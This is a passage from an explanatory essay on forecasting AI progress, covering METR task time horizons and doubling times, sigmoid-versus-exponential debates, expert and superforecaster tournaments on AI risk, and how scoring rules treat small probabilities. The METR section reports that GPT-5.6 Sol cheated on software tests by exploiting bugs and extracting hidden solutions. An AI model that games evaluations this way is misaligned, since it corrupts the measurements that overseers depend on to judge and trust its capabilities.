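Here p is the probability that the system completes a task that takes a person t minutes, a reflects the system's ability, and b is how fast its odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The 50% task time horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.5. METR also reports an 80% task time horizon, which is always shorter.

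An AI system's task time horizon can be much shorter when higher reliability is required. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply that each doubling of a task's length cut the odds of success by about a third. If the same relationship held for much shorter tasks, the system would have been 99% reliable only on tasks of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% figures because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

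METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that AI systems usually finish much faster than people do. People often misread the measure as the length of time an AI system can work alone. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer seeing the project for the first time, and someone who knew the project well would need less time.

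*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's 50% estimates up to Claude Opus 4.6. The table adds later ones.

| System | Released or measured | 50% task time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours (first estimate: 2 hours 17 minutes) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 |
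| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to over 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The last few rows are much less certain than the first. To measure a system, METR needs both tasks that the system can do and tasks that it can't, and few tasks are left that the best systems can't do. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours with these tasks are unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated by exploiting bugs and extracting hidden solutions. Its estimate ranges so widely because it depends on how METR counts the cheating, and METR doesn't consider any of the values reliable.

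METR responded by adding longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the first results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The figure for GPT-6 Astra and a new doubling time of about 3.6 months both come from this update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes both numbers from a report in The Information.

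A subtler problem with the unit is that equal multiples of human time don't always represent equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A system therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Difficulty could also rise unusually slowly or steeply for tasks beyond 30 hours, so the task time horizon might jump or stall while AI improved at the same rate as before.

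### What three doubling times do to a forecast

In January 2026, METR calculated doubling times of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The table extends each trend from the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A month of work is 167 hours, as METR defines it.

| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Task time horizon in November 2027 | Reaches a month of work |
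|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 300-fold | About 8 months of work | February 2027 |
| 131 days | About 48-fold | About 6 weeks of work | September 2027 |
| 196 days | About 13-fold | About a week and a half of work | August 2028 |

All three rates come from the same measurements and differ only in the year the fit begins, but that choice changes the two-year forecast by a factor of 22. Over three months, the fastest trend predicts a task time horizon less than 50% longer than the slowest does. Small differences in growth compound, as they do in an epidemic. Readers cannot tell from a single date two years out which doubling time the forecaster chose, so the forecaster should at least give the dates that the other doubling times imply.

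Epidemic forecasters can restart their forecasts from new counts each week. METR can do the same whenever a company releases a new model, but it has trouble measuring the starting point. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13, which equals two years of growth on the slowest trend.

The uncertainty also means that AI could progress faster than forecast. In March 2025, METR calculated that AI would reach month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031 if the trend continued, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). All three rows of the table give an earlier date. If GPT-6 Astra can do a week's work and the 3.6-month doubling time holds, AI will reach month-long tasks in the spring of 2027.

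That doubling time is about 110 days, between the two faster rates in the table. It shows rapid growth but no doubling of the pace, which fits Mowshowitz's remark about public models. If the pace has doubled, the growth is squared, so a sevenfold gain in a year becomes almost 50-fold. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz advises people to prepare both for superintelligence arriving in 2027 and for it not arriving, since small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the date greatly.

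### Schrittwieser's predictions

Schrittwieser predicted that AI models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of that year. Schrittwieser also predicted that models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027.

The first prediction came true at a 50% success rate. The central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February, though its interval extended below that, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in May. The prediction failed at an 80% success rate, where Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's task time horizon at about four hours, one doubling short of eight. Schrittwieser based his argument on METR's 50% chart, so the 50% result is the fairer test of what he meant. But an employer who heard that AI could work alone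 for a full day would probably expect it to succeed more than half the time.

Schrittwieser's forecast did better than a simple baseline of no change, which would have left the task time horizon at the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR had estimated for GPT-5. Extending METR's trend from GPT-5 would have given eight hours in January, April or late July 2026, depending on the doubling time. Schrittwieser's date was towards the cautious end of that range, and the trend continued. His success supports short extrapolations of METR's measurements, but it doesn't test his claim that people underestimate the consequences.

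Schrittwieser's first prediction looks weaker on real work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates that OpenAI published for its own researchers' tasks. In October 2026, several months after Schrittwieser's deadline, AI agents working without human intervention completed 35% of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, which is still below 50%.

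His second prediction has until 31 December to come true, and the result will depend on what counts as matching an expert. In METR's November tests, AI models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But a model could fail these tests and still match experts in many industries on written tasks with clear instructions. The third prediction will be hard to score because "frequently" and "many" have no agreed threshold.

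Shumer made a bolder claim that is easier to check. He wrote that if AI can do a task even roughly today, it will almost certainly do it nearly perfectly in six months. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. Seven months later they completed 46%, which is a remarkable improvement but still far from perfect.

### Does every exponential level off?

People who doubt that AI trends will continue often argue that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts this but argues that growth may continue far past the point people are worried about before it flattens. He lists forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would flatten. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would stabilise, but they kept falling. Energy forecasters predicted year after year that the growth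 of solar power would slow, but it didn't.

His favourite example is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which fitted a sigmoid to METR's own data on the 50% task time horizons of 15 leading models. The inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

A sigmoid of this kind reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling. METR had put OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, at about 110 minutes, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and GPT-5, from August, at 137. The fitted curve must therefore have had a ceiling of around four hours. METR had already published an estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which was missing from the paper's data. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which it put at about 12 hours after correcting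 a calculation error in March.

The fitting method helps explain the error. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the task time horizon itself, whereas METR fits its logarithm. If a curve puts GPT-4 at 12 minutes instead of 4, the squared error is 64. If it is only 10% off for a model at 160 minutes, the squared error is 256, so the newest few models largely determine the shape of the sigmoid. METR's method gives a threefold error the same weight wherever it occurs, which suits an exponential trend. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two fits is not fair.

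They also claimed less than Alexander suggests. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts are. Their second model is more interesting than the simple sigmoid. It treats an AI system's ability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the later training in step-by-step reasoning, each with its own sigmoid. They estimate that the first slowed in November 2024 and that the second would begin to slow in June 2026. They prove that a product of several such sigmoids, with evenly spaced inflection points, looks exponential until the last one flattens. On this view, exponential growth lasts as long as researchers keep finding new technologies to add.

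The second model's forecast stayed close to METR's until July 2026 and then began to flatten. METR's November update is evidence against this flattening, although it's early and the update uses new tasks.

Alexander describes technology in much the same way. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, from propellers to ramjets, each of which reached its limit before a better one replaced it. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h, when no country wanted to pay for the next generation. Alexander and Ge et al. therefore agree on how such trends work but disagree about what to expect when nobody knows whether another breakthrough is coming.

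Ge and colleagues leave that to experts on AI. Alexander proposes Lindy's Law as a default. Under this rule, a trend that has lasted some time will probably last about as long again. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted T years stops within the next t years with probability t/(T + t). He dates the AI trend from 2019, seven years ago, so the probability that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

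The result depends on when the trend began. Someone who dates it from 2024, when METR's fastest doubling time starts, gets 2/4, or 50%. Choosing a starting date is the reference class problem again. Lindy's Law is a reasonable correction for someone who feels sure that the trend is about to stop, but it depends too much on the starting date to provide a probability for policy.

Alexander also says that people who claim AI will never reach some frightening level must explain why. That is a fair demand of anyone who forecasts a plateau, but not of a doubter who suspends judgement, because that person has made no such forecast.

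### Why early data rarely fix the turning point

An exponential and a logistic curve with the same early growth are almost identical at first. If E is the value on the exponential, h the value on the logistic curve and K the ceiling, then

h = E × (1 − h/K)

At a tenth of its ceiling, the logistic curve is only 10% below the exponential. At the turning point, where it reaches half the ceiling, it is 50% below. For the task time horizon, that is a delay of one doubling, or roughly three to six months. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends from less than half the central estimate to more than five times it, so METR could easily miss a 50% shortfall in any one model. METR rejects the logistic curve partly because small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings when only the left side of the curve is available.

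The data can't show whether a turning point is close or far off, even if an exponential curve fits them well.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty, as the simulated outbreaks and the American case forecasts described earlier showed. But they can learn about the turning point from sources other than the curve, such as blood surveys, contact tracing and the size of the population. For AI, the closest equivalents are estimates of how much more computing power companies can build and pay for. These can support a forecast for a few years, but forecasters can't tell from them whether researchers will find another method as productive as reasoning.

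### From longer tasks to a changed society

In an epidemic, the number of infections is closely tied to the harm. Modellers can estimate the share of infected people who die and use it to convert a curve of infections into one of deaths, with an error they can describe. Nobody has measured a similar ratio for converting AI task time horizons into lost jobs or economic growth.

METR itself says that a task time horizon of eight hours would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Its tasks come mainly from software, its human completion times come from people new to the work, and most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. In its research, AI systems did worse on messier tasks. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two longstanding critics of claims about AI, praise METR's technical report as careful but object to people using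 the graph to predict that AI will soon do most hour-long cognitive work.

OpenAI's records give some idea of how far AI's performance on real work falls short of METR's trend. Naam calculates that on real work, AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extending METR's trend to the newest models gives a figure 33 to 41 times as long. Part of this gap comes from how the tasks are timed, because OpenAI's researchers already know their projects and METR's contractors don't. METR estimated that this difference in familiarity could account for a factor of up to ten.

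Whether real work is catching up depends on the success rate required. Applying METR's curve to the two bands of OpenAI tasks that TechRadar reports, and representing each band by its midpoint, gives a 50% task time horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2026 and a little over two hours in October. This horizon doubles roughly every five months, not far behind METR's trend. By the same calculation, the 80% horizon rises from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are very rough because they rest on only two bands, but they would explain how Naam can see slow progress where others see an exponential. AI completes long tasks correctly much more often than before, but it still fails too many short ones for people to stop checking its work.

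The effort needed to check an agent's work affects what employers do. An agent that completes half of its four-hour tasks can be very valuable to a programmer who can test the result in a minute, but much less valuable to an accountant who would have to redo the audit to find the mistake. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (2026), written when Claude Mythos Preview set its record, argues that a new record won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control. How quickly they do so will also depend on who is liable for errors and how fast managers can reorganise the work, neither of which METR's tasks measure.

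## What a forecaster's track record can show

A forecaster who has neither a tested model nor similar past cases can still ask people to trust her because she has been right before. Teams that forecast Covid deaths have thousands of scored predictions to support such a claim. People who forecast transformative AI have far fewer, and most of those are about how AI systems will score on tests a few years ahead.

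### When experience produces skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein began with opposite attitudes to experts. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under time pressure without comparing options. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well, until statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. In their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they nevertheless agreed on when to trust an expert's judgement.

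"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable signs of what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those signs. Burning buildings often show signs that they are about to collapse, and experienced fire commanders have seen many fires. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can detect some infections before blood tests do. A stock trader may have just as many years of practice, but if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

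Feedback can also mislead forecasters. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

An expert's confidence doesn't show whether she meets the two conditions, because a mistaken intuition can feel as convincing as a sound one. Skill at one task also doesn't guarantee skill at a similar one. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail, and auditors may be good at checking unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and consider it normal.

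They were writing about intuitive judgement, not computer models. But modellers also use judgement when they choose assumptions, and need results to learn which choices work. The table applies the two conditions to four kinds of forecast.

| Forecast | Reliable signs | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Covid deaths in the next few weeks | Recent cases and deaths | Every week |
| Covid deaths over the next year | Few, because new variants and policies matter | One result a year |
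| AI test scores next year | Past scores and growth in computing power | Within months |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | None that anyone has tested | None that anyone could use |

Epidemic forecasters therefore meet both conditions only for short horizons, where AI forecasters also partly meet them. The contrast is greatest between a forecast of next week's deaths and a forecast of extinction, but it is due as much to the horizon as to the subject.

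### Experts and superforecasters

Philip Tetlock spent about 15 years studying experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events, and published his results in 2005. As Kahneman and Klein summarise them, highly educated and experienced experts predicted political events no better than untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the environment, because they think history is too complex to forecast over long periods. They ask how anyone could have predicted what the twentieth century would have been like if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female.

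Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. He and his colleagues identified *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, who tend to have training in combining varied information and correcting for psychological biases. The superforecasters' record consists mainly of political and economic questions that resolve within about two years. It is consistent with the earlier finding, because some people can be good at forecasting politics a year ahead even if nobody can do it thirty years ahead.

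### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock was one of the organisers, tried to extend these methods to human extinction. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains the hope that combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill would produce good predictions that both groups could accept.

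Over four stages, participants forecast alone, then worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts. They could win money for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Some of the 172 questions would resolve within two years, but others concerned 2050 or 2100. For dates after 2030, the institute used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

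Rose Hadshar and the institute wrote up the AI results, including the median forecasts. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included a fall in population to below 5,000.

| Risk from AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
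| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The two groups' forecasts overlap somewhat, which the medians don't show. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median. Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, so a few more or fewer worried experts could have shifted the group's median noticeably.

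Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved the other's views much in four months of argument. They find this puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody will soon prove them wrong. In support of the second explanation, they note that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

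In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, some participants gave more ordinary reasons why the groups still disagreed. One usually waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the argument by then. Another doubted that people could settle such complicated disagreements in comment threads and would have preferred calls. So the tournament's format didn't bring the groups to agreement, but a better one might have.

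The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together a smaller group for *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Its 22 participants, who disagreed about AI, looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds the most. The worried participants put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the institute found that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

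### Who underestimated AI

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's questions. Its report, summarised in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows that both groups had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

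| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters did clearly worse than the experts. Multiplying the four probabilities makes the combined result about 65 times more likely under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters', but this exaggerates the difference because it treats the outcomes as independent. All four largely reflect the same surprise, that language models improved quickly, so a forecaster who missed one would probably miss the others.

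By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The experts were further off on both questions. The tournament therefore doesn't support a general rule that forecasters underestimate technology or that experts on a technology forecast it best.

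Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula. Combining forecasts had also helped with Covid, where the ensemble clearly beat the no-change baseline.

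Simple formulas have often predicted better than experts. Kahneman and Klein recall that Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in 1954 and found that simple statistical rules beat human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, in almost every case. But the Forecasting Research Institute attributes the formulas' success in the tournament to the questions, many of which asked about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A formula that predicts no change will do well on such questions but will miss a large change when one comes.

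Before these results were available, Narayanan and Kapoor advised readers who gave any weight to the tournament's estimates to prefer the superforecasters to the AI experts, arguing that forecasting experts usually outperform specialists. The AI experts did better on the AI questions. That weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' view of how fast AI will improve, although four related outcomes are too few to justify preferring the AI experts on every question about AI.

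### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute is now surveying a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth round. Panellists gave dates for artificial general intelligence, forecast the near-term growth of METR's task time horizon, and updated the panel's summer 2025 forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040.

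Nobody can score the dates or the forecasts for 2040 yet. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that recent test results suggest the median expert is again substantially underestimating progress. The panellists also disagree widely: a quarter of the superforecasters expect AI to score at least 60% by 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, while the median forecasts are low. The institute plans to identify which panellists prove most accurate and examine their other beliefs.

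Readers can easily misunderstand the panel's numbers. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw* (2025) quotes the actual question, in which panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected its wording, as a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* noted.

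Forecasters who made predictions for 2025 alone did better than the forecasters of 2022. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in its survey was about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI. But these forecasters were looking less than a year ahead, and they already knew how surprising the previous years had been.

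### Scoring small probabilities

An evaluator checks a probability by scoring it against the outcome. If a forecaster gives an event probability q, her *logarithmic score* is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. This score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. Her *Brier score* is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, and lower is better. Both are proper scoring rules, like the weighted interval score.

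| Probability given | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 1% | −4.6 | −0.010 | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in a million | −13.8 | −0.000001 | Almost 1 | Almost 0 |

Under either rule, a forecaster who gives an unlikely event a 1% chance instead of one in a million scores only slightly worse if the event doesn't happen. If it does happen, the logarithmic rule heavily penalizes a forecast of one in a million and gives a forecast of zero a score of minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset.

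Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster could exaggerate *tail risks* (very unlikely, very harmful outcomes) for her whole career and no one could tell from her scores. Suppose forecaster A puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% and forecaster B puts it at one in a million. A may have the better record only because she is slightly better at everyday questions, and she could still be overstating tiny risks by a factor of thousands.

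Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how hard it is to detect errors about rare events from a track record. Forecasters F and G predict two different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always knows the true probability and reports it. G does the same but never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a true probability of one in 10,000. F is the better forecaster, but to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier rule. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore call this kind of error "simply empirically undetectable".

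### Checking the calculation

Let ε be G's minimum, here 0.01. F and G differ only on events whose true probability p is below ε. On such an event, F's expected lead in the logarithmic score is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

Averaged over all events, including the 99% that the floor doesn't affect, this is about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per event. Under the Brier rule, F's expected lead is (ε − p)², which averages ε³/3, or about 0.0000003 per event.

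Luck easily hides such small leads when F and G predict different events. One of them may happen to get more events that are close to a coin toss, which are harder to score well on. The variance of a single score is 0.25 under the logarithmic rule and about 0.04 under the Brier rule. (Narayanan and Kapoor use 0.1 for both.) With N events each, the difference between the two averages has a variance of twice that amount divided by N. F has a 95% chance of coming out ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, so

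N = 2 × 1.645² × variance / lead²

This gives about 2 billion events for the logarithmic score and 2 trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor get lower figures because they keep only the powers of ε, 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶, but their arithmetic is sound as a rough estimate.

The result depends on F and G answering different questions, but people in a forecasting tournament normally answer the same ones. F and G then get identical scores on every event with a true probability of 1% or more. Subtracting one score from the other removes all the luck on those events, leaving only the luck on the rare ones. For the logarithmic score, the variance of the difference on a single event is about ε²/4, the same as the expected lead. The number of shared questions needed is

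N = 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² = 10.8/ε²

or about 108,000. For the Brier score, the variance is about ε⁴/3 and the answer is 8.1/ε², or about 81,000. An evaluator can do much better still by asking only about events with true probabilities below 1%, because the other 99% of the questions contributed nothing.

| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for F and G | About 2 billion | About 2 trillion |
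| The same questions for both | About 108,000 | About 81,000 |
| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | About 1,080 | About 810 |

The logarithmic score in the third row is easy to check by hand. About five of every 1,000 such events happen. F gains an average of 0.005 points on each of the other 995, or five points in total, and loses an average of 0.5 points on each of the five that happen, or 2.5 points in total. F therefore leads by 2.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6.

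These figures assume that the total difference follows a bell curve, which is only roughly true when so few events happen. If we instead treat the number of events as a Poisson variable, the logarithmic score requires about 1,350 questions with probabilities below 1%, or about 135,000 of all kinds. Giving forecasters the same questions still reduces the number needed from billions to roughly a hundred thousand, and choosing rare events reduces it further, to roughly a thousand.

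An evaluator could detect G's error even without comparing G to F. If G gives a 1% chance to each of a thousand events, about ten should happen, but on average only five will. If 1% were right, five or fewer would happen only about 7% of the time. Seeing so few would be grounds for suspicion, and a few thousand forecasts would settle the question.

Larger exaggerations are easier to detect, so Narayanan and Kapoor's most dramatic example, a forecast of 1% that should have been one in a million, is among the easier cases. If a forecaster makes that error on 300 independent questions, it is likely that none of the events will happen. If 1% were right, that would occur only 5% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong that nobody could detect such a habit.

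### What remains of the tail-risk argument

The correction helps only if there are enough questions that concern rare events, resolve within a reasonable time and are largely independent of one another. The Covid-19 Forecast Hub collected hundreds of thousands of predictions, but deaths in neighbouring states and successive weeks rise and fall together, so the predictions amount to far fewer independent tests. The 2022 tournament has 38 resolved questions.

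The difficulty is more basic for extinction, because there is only one humanity and nobody can collect a record of repeated outcomes. To test the AI experts' 3%, an evaluator would want about 100 independent occasions on which AI might have caused extinction. A 3% chance on each occasion implies a 95% chance of at least one extinction, so if none occurred, the 3% would look too high.

Forecasters could build a record on other rare events, such as major cyberattacks or the failure of large banks. That would show whether a forecaster tends to exaggerate small probabilities in general, but not whether she understands what a superintelligent machine would do. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a forecaster who has an excellent record on elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Few people would believe her, because skill at predicting elections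 doesn't help with predicting aliens.

Scoring rules can detect exaggerated tail risks, but the conclusion about extinction estimates still holds because forecasters' track records lack relevant questions. It also applies to low estimates, since correctly predicting that many strange things would not happen is no evidence that a forecaster would recognise one that was going to happen.

Reciprocal scoring, which grades forecasters on how well they guess other people's answers, is a partial substitute for waiting until 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have tested it with some success, including on forecasts of the effects of Covid policies, where it worked as well as ordinary scoring. But it assumes that the best way to guess other people's answers is to think hard about the question. Now that the tournament's medians are public, a participant could repeat them instead.

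The results so far are hard to interpret. Among AI experts, the fifth who best predicted others' forecasts gave a median estimate of 0.24% for the risk of extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Among superforecasters, the best fifth gave 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Hadshar says this would justify giving more weight to low estimates if skill at predicting others' forecasts does indicate accuracy. But the best fifth of AI experts was only five people, and the superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, scored higher as a group because they were better at predicting one another.

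### Selection and incentives

People who give estimates of AI risk are not a random sample of those who could, and Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons to expect these estimates to be too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and anyone who believes that can reasonably fear it. In the AI safety community, a high estimate can also signal commitment to the cause. Many forecasters have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes extinction risks seriously.

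Readers of the tournament's announcement found some support for this in the full report. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about 51% dropped out, compared with 19%. One reader suggested that experts willing to spend months discussing the end of the world were probably unusually open to strange ideas, which might explain part of the gap between the groups.

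Selection could also make estimates too low. People become superforecasters by doing well on questions that resolve within a year or two, when most things change little. This favors people who habitually expect little change, and that habit may lead to poor forecasts when a technology is improving quickly. The superforecasters' low probabilities for AI's test scores fit this explanation but don't prove it. Another reader noted that several forecasters and groups with excellent recent records, including Samotsvety, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but admitted that the sample was very small.

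Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some biases may push estimates down, but they set those biases aside because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants restrictions. That may be a fair rule for policy, but it doesn't help to estimate the risk. Deciding how far to adjust a forecast requires considering biases in both directions, and nobody has measured either.

AI companies also have incentives in both directions. A company raising money benefits if investors expect AI to become very capable soon, but it may prefer that regulators hear less about the dangers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. It also asks for independent teams to test influential models.

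Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring rules inflate estimates. They argue that an uncertain forecaster should report the higher end of her range, because the logarithmic rule penalizes underestimates of rare events so severely. They put this more accurately in a footnote, where they say that a proper scoring rule rewards her for reporting the mean of her range.

When a forecaster is unsure how large a risk is, the mean of her estimates can be much higher than the middle one. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in a million, one in 10,000 or one in 100. The middle value is one in 10,000, but the mean is about one in 300. She should use the mean for a bet, but a reader might mistake it for her most typical guess, so a forecaster whose range is this wide should publish the range as well.

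The form of the question can matter even more. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute said that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected by the format, because they already had views on the subject or were used to using probabilities. But nobody had tested that, and even a much smaller effect could be larger than the difference between 3% and 0.38%.

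### Forecasts of technology over decades

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, judge that most past attempts to forecast AI were not very effective. They suggest this may be because forecasters usually tried to predict when machines would reach general intelligence, which nobody knew how to measure.

Their main counterexample is chess. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published a textbook that graphed the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965. By extending the line, they predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and one did. They had 30 years of data, a rating system that applied equally to people and machines, and a target only two years away. Forecasters of transformative AI have none of these advantages. People also remember this forecast because it was right, so it is weak evidence of how often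 such extrapolations succeed.

Surveys of AI researchers show that their long-range forecasts are unstable. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put it at 2060. Between the two surveys, the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Researchers can reasonably change their minds after a year of rapid progress, but a forecast that one year's news can move by decades was very uncertain.

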